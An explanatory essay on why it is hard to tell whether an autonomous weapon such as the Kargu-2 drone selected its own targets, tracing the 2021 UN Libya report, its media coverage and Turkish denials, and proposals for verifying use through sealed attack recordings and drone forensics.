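# Zachary Kallenborn on why the use of autonomous weapons is hard to verify

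## The 2021 UN report on drones in Libya and what it left unknown

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban or restrict such weapons. Any rule they adopt will raise the practical question of whether anyone outside the force that launched an attack can find out afterward if a person or the software picked the target. This question arose in a real case in 2021, when a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been used in the Libyan civil war. The panel did not show that those drones had selected their own targets.

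Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction at the University of Maryland and George Mason University, drew public attention to the passage on drones in the UN's Libya report in May 2021. In a second article, he asked whether anyone would know if a "killer robot" were used.

The answer depends on how the drone's target was chosen. In an operator-controlled attack, a person picks the target and directs or approves the strike during the flight. In a preset attack, the drone flies to coordinates that a person fixed before launch. In a software-selected attack, onboard software picks the target or aim point from what its sensors detect. People in the field also distinguish a human "in the loop", who selects and engages each target, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can override the machine. Many drones have terminal guidance, software that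 steers the weapon through the last part of its flight, often onto a target a person has already chosen. A drone can therefore fly its final seconds with no radio link and still be carrying out an operator-controlled attack.

### The offensive, the drone and the Panel

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) described a war that had stalled by the end of 2019. Forces under Khalifa Haftar held the access routes to Tripoli and had the better air power, while the internationally recognised Government of National Accord held the city. Turkey then signed a military agreement with the government and sent frigates, air-defence missiles, advisers and drones. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. Turkish-made howitzers and rocket launchers supported the breakout from Tripoli, Haftar's units fell back, and drones pursued them.

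One of those drones was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. The French analyst Olivier Dujardin described how it works in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. One soldier can operate it from a tablet. It can fly for 30 minutes, its radio link reaches five kilometres, and its charge weighs less than a kilogram. Dujardin reconstructed the normal attack sequence from STM's documents and promotional videos. The software recognises people and vehicles in the camera picture, the operator marks one, and the drone follows it. When ordered to attack, the drone dives without further steering. The link stays open so that the operator can call off the dive, but jamming in the last seconds will not stop it. Dujardin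 compares the drone to a fire-and-forget missile whose target a person has designated beforehand.

STM's website advertised a manual and an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2, with onboard machine-learning software for attacking vehicles and people. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, accepted this description in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) and treated the drone as an anti-personnel weapon that can select human targets by itself. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was warier. Its *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argues that drones which merely lock on to an object in their video and track it are more like heat-seeking missiles, and that contractors' claims about artificial intelligence are often not credible.

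The Panel's six experts had the job of monitoring UN sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo, not of determining whether a person or the drone itself had chosen the targets. Turkey violated the embargo by bringing the Kargu-2 into the country, however it was used afterwards. The passage on drones is in a six-paragraph subsection of the 548-page report. The Panel wrote that subsection to illustrate how illegal deliveries had changed the course of the war.

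### Paragraphs 63 and 64

The sentence that made the news, in paragraph 63, describes supply convoys and retreating Haftar units as "hunted down and remotely engaged". "Remotely" probably means only "from a distance", without implying a pilot at a control station, because the Panel later used "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" as general names for what the drones did.

The report describes the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The combat aerial vehicles are larger armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB-2, which a crew flies from the ground. Because the report joins the two classes with "or", its sentence is true even if the TB-2s did most of the hunting, and nobody can conclude from it that a Kargu-2 struck a particular convoy.

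The Panel gave the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions" as examples of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but did not define the term. Its list of abbreviations only expands the abbreviation, and its table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 simply as a loitering munition.

In the next sentence, the most important one, the Panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This describes how the weapons were set up, not an observed strike, and it fits more than one kind of strike. Software may have searched for a target and chosen it, or an operator may have marked a truck and left the dive to terminal guidance. A preset attack needs no data link either, although fixed coordinates are a poor way to hit a moving convoy. The word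 "find" is the best textual evidence that software selected the targets, but "capability" refers only to what a weapon can do, and "in effect" qualifies even that.

In paragraph 64, the Panel adds that both classes of drone continually harassed Haftar's units as they retreated and proved effective against the Pantsir S-1, a vehicle-mounted air-defence system. The passage's only statement about losses, "These suffered significant casualties", comes directly after the mention of the Pantsirs. The rest of that sentence, about switching to passive optical sensors to avoid jamming, makes sense only for the Pantsirs, but many readers took "these" to mean Haftar's soldiers. The Panel therefore reported no death from a Kargu-2. It also gave no date, place or number for any Kargu-2 strike. Dujardin and others took 27 March for the day of the attack, but it is the day the prime minister announced the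 offensive.

### The evidence behind the passage

A single footnote gives the sources for the whole subsection. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers on Turkey's part in the war, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. In *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, a story for the trade magazine Aviation Week, Trimble traced the Kargu-2 claim to one confidential source. This attaches the wrong footnote to the claim, because the note that reads "Confidential source" belongs to the last sentence of paragraph 63, which is about a Turkish system for jamming Haftar's drones. The Panel gave no separate source for the sentence on programming.

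The experts' general rules of evidence, in annex 3 of the report, were strict. They preferred genuine documents and their own observations on site, wanted several independent sources where they could not go themselves, and used nothing from social media without corroboration. When they investigated attacks on civilians, they studied craters, fragments and the splatter around the point of impact. Such traces can identify a munition, the direction it came from and sometimes the side that fired it, but not whether a person or a program chose the aim point.

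The Panel also faced pandemic travel restrictions and went to Libya in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began. Turkey, the state best placed to explain how the drones worked, answered three of the eleven letters the Panel sent it after February 2020. The Turkish government's Presidency of Defence Industries did not reply. The Panel's list of correspondents does not include STM.

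Annex 30, which the Panel cited in the key sentence, is a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. It is one of a series on the frigates, howitzers and air-defence guns that reached Libya, and it supports a table entry in which the Panel identified a transfer by Turkey on 27 May 2020. *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells* (Dettmer, 2021) adds that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found later. Both are evidence that the weapon was in the country. Determining whether a drone attacked autonomously would require drone forensics, the examination of the parts, software and data of recovered drones.

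Dujardin doubted that the Panel could have known the mode, because witnesses on the ground would have needed electronic-warfare receivers and advance knowledge of a drone's frequencies to tell whether it had a live link. He suspected that the experts had extrapolated from STM's sales literature. That is plausible given the sources they listed, but it remains a guess, because a "confidential military source" could be an officer who had watched the drones being set up. The Panel did not attribute the claim to either sales literature or a witness, so outsiders cannot tell which it came from.

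### From the Bulletin to the headlines

The report came out in March 2021, but the passage went unnoticed for two months, until David Hambling wrote about it in New Scientist and Kallenborn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly* (2021). Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would likely be the first known case of AI-based autonomous weapons killing someone. WRVO (2021) and other US public radio stations carried the line. He told a reporter for The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the Kargu-2 had clearly been in the fighting, but that it was unclear whether it had selected its own target and whether it had harmed anyone while doing so. The UN report, in his words, "heavily implies, but does not state" both.

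Much of the coverage left out the condition. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* repeats the headline from CNET, which quoted the UN sentence without the words "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, replaced the same words with an ellipsis in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*. Without them, the Kargu-2 is the only weapon that could have carried out the attack. Dettmer wrote that the Panel had found "swarm attacks", which paragraphs 63 and 64 do not mention. *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), published by Kallenborn's own George Mason University, also opens with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers", although it then quotes him as saying, "We don’t know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

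In early June, James Vincent of The Verge pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that machines killed anyone without human supervision, and that it was unclear whether the attacks had happened without a link to an operator. He too, though, read the "significant casualties" as Haftar's men. The law student Petra Rešlová reprinted his article for a Red Cross teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In it, Jack McDonald, a war-studies lecturer at King's College London, said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don’t necessarily know if it was". McDonald added that it was hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon because howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same battle.

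Vincent also objected to the Panel's vocabulary. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, circles for hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects, without an operator choosing the radar. If the Harpy counts as a killer robot, killer robots have existed for decades. This is relevant to Libya because the Panel listed a Harpy among the deliveries to the government's side. A weapon there may well have found its own target without being a Kargu-2 or using any machine learning.

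Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations made a related complaint to The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people kept over it or what effect it had. She did not consider Libya groundbreaking, because loitering munitions with considerable autonomy had already been used in several wars. Nasu thought the argument over a first robot killing was altogether misguided, since commanders must be able to tell fighters from civilians, and must spare the wounded and those surrendering, whether or not a person supervises the drone. He is right that the law applies either way, but a treaty that allowed supervised attacks and banned unsupervised ones would still require someone to find out which kind had taken place.

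### The Turkish denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the story in an interview with Nikkei Asia that The EurAsian Times reported. He said the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator presses a button, and the operator can cancel the attack until the end. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that "we are not there yet" with machines that attack by themselves. His account is hard to reconcile with STM's website, which offered an autonomous mode.

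Ismail Demir, Turkey's defence industry chief, conceded more. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." But he insisted that Turkey never engages a target it has not identified with complete certainty and that people control even the flight to the target. So the two men disagreed about whether the capability existed and about who navigates. Demir was also vouching for the chain of orders in the Turkish Armed Forces, while the Panel had described an offensive by Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers. Neither account included flight logs or any other record of a strike. By 2026 Güleryüz was celebrating the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargu drones at a Turkish exercise in an STM announcement, but that is not evidence of what an earlier version did in 2020.

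On the public record, the Libyan case comes to this:

- Established: Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 in breach of the embargo, the government's side had it during the 2020 fighting, and STM was advertising an autonomous mode.
- Implied: in at least some attacks on retreating forces, the drone's software found the target with no operator connected.
- Unknown: the mode of any single strike, when and where the strikes took place, and whether a Kargu-2 killed or wounded anyone.

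## Kallenborn's argument that autonomous use is hard to detect

In his first Bulletin article, Kallenborn asked whether a drone in Libya had attacked people by itself. His second, "If a killer robot were used, would we know?", was published in June 2021 and was about how anyone could find out. Some references date it to 2022, but World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost*, written soon after the headlines of late May 2021, already cites the argument. The Kargu-2 and drones like it can attack with or without an operator's control, so it will always be hard to tell which happened in a given case.

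A June 2021 newsletter from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, drew two narrower doubts from his writing in the Bulletin, that the UN's wording was vague and that STM may have exaggerated what its drone could do. A clearer UN report and a more candid account from STM would have removed both doubts. The two modes would still be hard to tell apart, in this war and in later ones, because the difficulty comes from the weapon's design.

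Kallenborn (2025) returned to the Libyan case in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* and explained why the difficulty of detecting autonomous use matters for arms control. If nobody outside the attacking force can tell whether a drone was operating autonomously, a state can break a rule on autonomous weapons unnoticed, and other states cannot enforce the rule.

### One drone, two ways of attacking

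Kallenborn wrote that a lethal autonomous weapon may look the same from the outside as a remotely operated one. According to another article in Lawfare, the security-law publication that carried his piece, a possible ban would face the same problem because one physical system could work in both roles, with only the control software differing. The problem extends beyond the Kargu-2. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces with Turkish and Israeli loitering munitions in autumn 2020, and The Nation Thailand reported that outsiders could not know whether people had made the final decision to strike each target.

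This holds only for weapons that have both modes. If a drone has no software for recognising targets, an investigator who identifies the model knows that the drone did not choose its own target. But weapons without an autonomous mode may become less common. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018), a group of scholars who favour a ban, warned that a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software to become autonomous. A state could prepare that software in secret while declaring that the vehicle is under human control.

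Some drones would not even need new software, because autonomy might be "just a setting", in Kallenborn's words. He added that a drone can carry machine vision for terminal guidance, and chips designed for artificial intelligence, and still have a person in or on the loop. Finding those parts in a wreck therefore shows only that the drone might have been able to operate autonomously.

In his June 2021 statement to George Mason University, Kallenborn said that, given the agreed facts about Libya, the only open question was whether an operator had chosen to use the autonomous mode against people. He assumed that this mode worked, which STM's chief executive denied. If Kallenborn was right, investigators would have to reconstruct a choice that one operator made on a tablet. Inspecting the drones before the war would not have helped, because the operator could have changed the setting afterwards.

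### What an attack leaves behind

The Kargu-2 drone could pursue its target, dive and explode in the same way whether an operator marked the target or the software picked it. That choice happens earlier, and neither the crater nor a bystander's video would show it. Footage from the drone's camera might show an operator's mark, but the attacker holds that footage and decides what to release.

In its June 2021 commentary on Libya, UNIDIR shared Dujardin's doubt that witnesses on the ground could have told whether the drones had a link to an operator. It added that even examining the inside of a weapon will not always show what it can do. Kallenborn also describes verification as difficult rather than impossible, and his 2025 proposal depends on what can be learned from recovered drones.

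The people who know whether a weapon operated autonomously are the crew, their commanders and sometimes the manufacturer, and all of them have reasons to distort the truth. A company selling drones benefits from making them sound sophisticated, while a government under scrutiny has reason to stress human control. UNIDIR distrusted both contractors' claims and malign actors' assurances that a person is always in the loop.

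According to Project Ploughshares' *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*, a Turkish delegate told informal UN talks in the summer of 2021 that the Kargu-2 drone was remotely controlled. An STM video showed the drone homing in on a target and exploding among mannequins. The video shows that the drone can hit a person-sized target, but it does not refute the delegate, because it would look the same if an operator had chosen the mannequin.

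Some statements by interested parties are still useful, however. An admission that embarrasses the speaker deserves more weight than a boast or a denial, and the Turkish defence industry chief made such an admission when he conceded that his country could field the technology. Soldiers also talk or defect, and foreign intelligence services intercept orders. Autonomous use is therefore harder to hide than the physical evidence suggests, although a government that learns of it from an intercept may not want to reveal its source.

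### From an unnoticed breach to a weak rule

Kallenborn argues that verification matters because it lets states trust that others are keeping an agreement, and because it lets them identify and punish a violator, which may deter others.

Poor detection weakens deterrence. Suppose a government gains *g* from breaking the rule and loses *c* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. The government benefits on average from breaking the rule whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *c*. If one breach in twenty is detected, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain to deter a breach. A country at war has a great deal to gain from a weapon that works, and states rarely impose penalties that large on it.

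Repeated use can make detection more likely. If each attack independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of fifty attacks is exposed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Kallenborn's argument is therefore strongest for a few strikes in a remote place, as in Libya, and weaker for a weapon that an army uses every day. The chances accumulate only if something can go wrong for the attacker each time, such as a drone failing to explode or a soldier talking. Finding more destroyed drones does not help if they all look like remotely piloted ones.

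Poor detection also harms states that follow the rule. Even if a government always let its operators choose the targets, the wreckage and its denial would look the same as a violator's. Turkey may have been in that position in 2021. Governments have less reason to comply if they get no credit for it.

### Detection is not attribution

Detection means establishing whether an attack was autonomous, and attribution means establishing who carried it out. In Libya, attribution was easier because the UN Panel had traced the Kargu-2 to Turkey and to the government's side, but whether the attack was autonomous remained unknown. In another case, investigators might recover a drone with a readable log of how it picked its target but find no evidence of who launched it.

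Punishing a state for breaking a rule on autonomous weapons requires tracing a strike to that state and showing that the strike broke the rule. These two tasks call for different evidence.

Investigators must determine whether a drone was in autonomous mode before they know whom in the attacking force to question. If an operator picked the target, responsibility starts with that operator, but if the software did, it starts with whoever switched the mode on and decided where and when the drone would search.

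### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Kallenborn contrasts autonomy with uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons. Enrichment requires cascades, long series of connected centrifuges that gradually raise the share of the fissile isotope. Cascades need buildings, power and specialised equipment, and inspectors can count them, fit them with seals and cameras, and sample the surfaces around them. Kallenborn argues that arms control has traditionally focused on what states make and acquire because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all require special materials and skills. A simple autonomous weapon, however, requires only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

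The contrast holds for nuclear weapons but less well for biological ones, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. The contrast also depends on what a treaty forbids. Most nuclear agreements limit possession, so a hidden enrichment plant is itself a breach. Factory inspections could not detect violations of a rule that let armies own dual-mode drones but banned using the autonomous mode against people.

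Autonomy does leave some signs before a war. ICRAC argued that militarily powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms designed to attack major weapon systems, would need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. This is a fair objection to treating autonomy as only code, but it applies much less to a small quadcopter that a single soldier carries, and an army already at war can test its weapons at the front. Even a fully visible test programme would show that a state had the capability without showing whether anyone had used it.

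Kallenborn therefore advises regulators to shift their effort from production to use. He wants them to check during or after combat whether a weapon attacked autonomously, and to fund the technical research that such checks require.

### Bans without verification

One reply to Kallenborn is that states have adopted bans they could not verify, and that such bans work through stigma. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, yet nearly every state has joined it, and open use of germs as weapons has become almost unthinkable. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay on ICRAC's website, proposes the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty, and treats the near-universal repugnance at machines making that decision as the "engine" of a campaign for one.

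People do not automatically find a new weapon repugnant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *From nuclear bombs to killer robots* notes that Americans first knew the atomic bomb as the weapon that had ended the war, and so found it hard to see as immoral. Campaigners therefore have reason to establish a norm before autonomous weapons are credited with a victory.

The biological ban also shows that stigma does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The disease itself was evidence of a violation, because anthrax in the lungs of people living downwind of a military plant is hard to explain innocently. A drone killing a soldier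 would not by itself show that a ban on autonomous weapons had been broken, because a treaty would probably still allow a human pilot to do the same thing.

But stigma also works through insiders. The engineers who write targeting software and the officers who train crews know what they are building and ordering, and a clear prohibition gives them grounds to refuse. An unverified ban could therefore restrain governments that follow their own lawyers' advice. It would do little to restrain the early adopters UNIDIR expected, who would be willing to try highly imperfect weapons with little concern for the harm they cause.

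### Judging an attack by its effects

International lawyers reply instead that it may not matter whether a drone was operating autonomously. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Nasu argues that commanders can meet their legal duties without supervising each strike. They can confine a drone to an area where they expect no civilians and take every feasible precaution to make sure none are there. They remain accountable for the result, and the law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. An investigator can examine who died and where without learning whether an operator was connected.

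Some critics of autonomous weapons reject this because they object to the weapons themselves and not to poor decisions about how to use them, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). They argue that if computers cannot exercise the necessary judgment, or behave too unpredictably, using the weapons is unlawful even when a particular strike happens to hit a soldier.

One of Nasu's own examples also shows why it can matter whether a drone was operating autonomously. Its image recognition may fail to detect that someone is unconscious, and the drone would then not spare the wounded as the law requires. Nasu writes that knowingly using a system that cannot meet this requirement may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a serious violation. To prove this, a prosecutor would first have to show that the system, not a pilot, had carried out the attack, but the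 bodies would look the same either way. If the software's role in each strike is unknown, a list of strikes also can't be used to work out how often it mistakes civilians for fighters.

### When the definition fails first

UNIDIR's commentary on the drones in Libya raises the problem of deciding which weapons count as autonomous, which must be settled before their use can be detected. According to the commentary, the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not rank objectives or apply the laws of war. People had also programmed them for the mission, which is itself a form of human control. The commentary concluded that they were "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". Many future weapons will be similarly hard to classify, and a definition broad enough to include them may be too vague to mean anything.

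UNIDIR (2023) later made the point more generally, defining autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals and calling it "not a binary characteristic". An officer might order a drone to destroy any tank inside a marked square during the next twenty minutes. One government could say that the officer chose the target and another that the software did, and a complete flight log would not settle their dispute.

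Asking only whether a person chose a particular tank avoids much of this trouble. A full record could show that, however sophisticated the drone was. UNIDIR reports that government experts in the UN talks have considered a similar "technology-neutral" approach, which defines autonomy by the human role in using a weapon and not by the weapon's technical features. But this approach makes detection harder, because evidence of the human role may lie in orders and on control screens, far from the wreck. UNIDIR had already warned in its commentary that even a universally accepted definition would be difficult to check against any given system.

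### Kallenborn's position on a ban

Kallenborn told George Mason University in June 2021 that he did not support a broad ban on autonomous weapons. He cited the complexity of defining them, not the difficulty of detecting their use. He did want governments to discuss how to limit the serious risks, particularly those from massive swarms of autonomous drones and from autonomous control over chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He thought Libya was not a particularly clear example of autonomous use, but hoped the attention it received would start that discussion.

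In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk for a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Kallenborn argued that an armed, fully autonomous swarm could be large enough to count as a weapon of mass destruction by any threshold. He said its complexity would add to the weaknesses of machine decision-making, so it could not discriminate effectively between targets.

Limits on autonomous drone swarms and on autonomous control of nuclear weapons would be easier to justify than a broad ban, but the two limits would not be equally easy to check. A swarm is easy to see, and Kallenborn points out that individual operators are unlikely to be steering hundreds of drones at once, although drones on preset GPS routes could look like an autonomous swarm. Autonomous control of a nuclear arsenal would be hidden inside a state's command system, where outsiders might find no sign of it before a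 launch.

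## Proposals for checking how a weapon was used, 2021 to 2025

Researchers had earlier asked whether anyone could tell that an attack had been autonomous. By 2025 they were working out how investigators could do so. Some proposed that inspectors examine weapons before they were used. Others proposed that armies keep sealed records of every attack, or that investigators rely on wreckage and observation, without the attacker's help.

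### Inspecting the weapon beforehand

The most direct check would be to read the drone's software. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, worked out how inspectors might do that without seeing everything. Of the drone's subsystems, such as navigation, fuel and weapons release, a government would open only weapons release, as a "verification zone", and keep secret parts closed. Inspectors would assume that any closed part might contain AI, then trace where an order to fire could come from. The drone would pass if the order could come only from open parts that lead back to a person, and fail if it could come from a closed part.

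An army could change the code after the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt added a tamper check based on a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one bit gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. Inspectors could keep the hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one on their next visit, or fit the drone with a device that broadcasts the current hash.

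The German physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann thought inspection was a weak check. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he argued that armed forces would find it far too intrusive and could upload software that allows autonomous attack soon after passing. Hashing the software helps detect such a change only if inspectors can return or the device keeps transmitting, and an army at war is unlikely to want its drones to transmit.

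Drones with two modes are also hard to check, because if the mode is only a setting, the code and its hash may be identical in both. Mittelsteadt's inspectors would avoid this problem by failing any drone whose recognition software could reach the trigger, but that would suit only a treaty that banned owning such drones.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the mounting points under a wing. Altmann prefers such a ban in principle but considers it unattainable, since about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. He also quotes an American commission on AI and national security, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

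Altmann and Mark Gubrud, a fellow member of ICRAC, had looked for a way around this problem years earlier. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) proposed checking that a person controlled each attack instead of checking that a weapon lacked autonomy. A government can keep evidence of what its drone's operator did more easily than it can prove that the drone lacks autonomy.

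### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, sketched a system for keeping that evidence, and Altmann restated it in 2024. It presupposes a treaty under which an accountable person must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international organisation that checks compliance. It works like this:

1. A recorder at the control station stores the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack.
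2. A recorder on the weapon notes the launch or shot and its time. The attacking state keeps both recordings.
3. Software computes a hash of each recording. Devices called "glass boxes", whose design is public, store the hashes with time stamps.
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time stamp to the glass box on the weapon. Their presence there shows that the two were in contact. The station's time must be the earlier one, because an order given after the shot cannot have caused it.
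5. The treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure channel.
6. Months later, when the recordings have lost their military value, the organisation asks to see some of them and computes the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the recordings since the attack.

The organisation could check attacks picked at random or challenge suspicious ones. It would not watch the battlefield live, and anyone who stole its database would get only meaningless characters.

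The system is effective mostly because the hash exists before a government learns of an accusation. The government cannot then invent a video of a careful operator, since it would have had to prepare the fake by the time of the attack. The system also helps governments that follow the rule. Sealed recordings could have supported or disproved Turkey's denials in 2021.

The recordings would also help with the dispute over what counts as a person choosing a target. Gubrud and Altmann complained that American military policy relied on an operator "selecting" targets without specifying whether the operator had to move a cursor onto one or could just say "Go". They suggested requiring one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition. A commander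 who saw only a box labelled "vehicle" would have to hold fire, and the recording would show what was on the screen.

However, a matching hash proves only that a recording hasn't been changed since it was hashed. A crew could still stage the recording by filming an operator pressing a button while software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and in 2024 Altmann still listed cheating among the problems that needed systematic study.

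Drones that explode on impact, such as the Kargu-2, are harder to check because they destroy their own recorder. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. But the attacker would then hold all the evidence, with no second device to compare it against. Jamming could also cut off the last seconds of data, when terminal guidance takes over. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to devise rules for these weapons. This is a large gap, because they include the drones that started the debate.

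A state might also use drones it never registered. A treaty could treat an attack without a recording as a breach, but investigators would first have to prove whose drone it was.

### What states would have to accept

Governments would have to let inspectors onto their bases, let observers attend their military exercises, and fit glass boxes to consoles and weapons. They would also have to exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, and hand over recordings of real attacks, usually within about a year. Much of this has precedents. European states exchanged photographs and technical data on tanks and other heavy weapons under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

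Altmann expects the technical and financial burden to be small, since armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely used. He sees political will as the main obstacle. His argument is convincing for a large armed drone flown from a permanent control station, but less so for cheap quadcopters. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and giving each team a tamper-proof recorder and filming its console would be a serious undertaking.

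States could adopt this voluntarily, without a treaty. Altmann proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. Probably only governments that expect the recordings to clear them would volunteer, but refusing would become more awkward once others had joined.

### Signs that outsiders can observe

Kallenborn proposes checking how a weapon was used through drone forensics, which does not need the attacker's consent. *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Plichta for the RUSI Journal, presented drone forensics as an emerging tool for national and global security. His 2025 essay, which grew out of that article, urged regulators to check use instead of production. In it he lists signs that a drone attacked autonomously, but considers none of them sufficient alone.

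One sign of autonomous use is speed, because a computer can notice a target and act on it faster than a person can, and suitable sensors might record the difference. If a truck leaves cover and a drone turns towards it within a fraction of a second, software may have selected the truck, or an operator may have marked it minutes earlier and left the tracking software to wait for it. Observers would also need to know when the drone could first have seen the truck. A slow reaction doesn't show that a person chose the target, since a loitering munition can circle for a long time before picking one by itself. Altmann treats suspicious speed only as a reason to ask for the recordings, which seems about right.

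A large, coordinated swarm is harder to imitate with human pilots. Preset routes can look similar, so Kallenborn also looks for a swarm that changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens. Even that may show only that the drones can navigate together, since drones given targets by a commander before launch could still avoid one another and fly around a new air-defence battery. Software is more likely to have chosen the targets if the drones divide up ones that nobody could have known about at launch, such as vehicles that arrived later, though an operator with a working link might have reassigned a few of the drones.

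Intercepted messages can reveal intentions that no sensor could pick up. Intelligence services may overhear orders to use autonomous attack, or officers discussing plans for it. But the plans may not be carried out, and soldiers may say "autonomous" when they mean terminal guidance or automatic navigation. A commander who suspects that the enemy is listening may also exaggerate. The most useful intercept would be an order for a particular unit to switch on autonomous attack at a particular time, which investigators could then match with a drone recovered from where that unit was operating.

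Doctrine, training and public policy are weaker evidence about a single attack, but they help show how plausible an accusation is. An army that relies on software to select targets has to train crews to use it and decide who may authorise its use. Kallenborn notes that such material is useful only as far as states are open about it. A manual may also describe weapons that the army does not yet have, and a unit at the front may do what the manual forbids. Using this evidence is also somewhat unfair, since a government that publishes its rules gives its accusers more material than one that publishes nothing.

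### What a recovered drone can show

Wrecked drones may offer the best opportunity to check how a weapon was used. Armies that use drones in great numbers lose many of them, and investigators can take the wrecks apart. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace weapons' components to their makers, which mainly helps with attribution. Finding out how a drone attacked requires other evidence from the same wreck.

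Investigators can start with how the weapon communicates. Kallenborn considers a drone that seems unable to receive remote input strong evidence of autonomous operation. It is certainly strong evidence that nobody steered the drone in flight, but a preset drone does not need a receiver either, and a fire may have destroyed a receiver that the drone did have. Some drones also take commands through an optical fibre and carry no radio receiver for that purpose. A working receiver is less conclusive because, as Gubrud observed, a weapon with a communications link may still be able to operate without it.

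Specialised AI chips also give uneven evidence, and finds in Ukraine support Kallenborn's caution about them. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only, in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, that the module "may indicate" AI in the weapon. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found that Ukraine's public database lists Nvidia parts from both reconnaissance and attack drones. A reconnaissance drone can use fast image processing for purposes unrelated to choosing whom to attack.

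Kallenborn also thinks the absence of an AI chip would strongly suggest that a drone cannot operate autonomously. But Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors can run AI and may be enough for small drones. A missing AI chip is therefore stronger evidence against autonomy in a large, fast aircraft, which has to process a lot of data at once, than in a quadcopter.

Software offers more direct evidence of how a weapon was used. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found unencrypted, readable object-recognition code in a wreck. Such code shows what a drone could recognise, but not whether the drone or its operator chose the target. The Kargu-2, for example, also uses recognition software when its operator marks the target.

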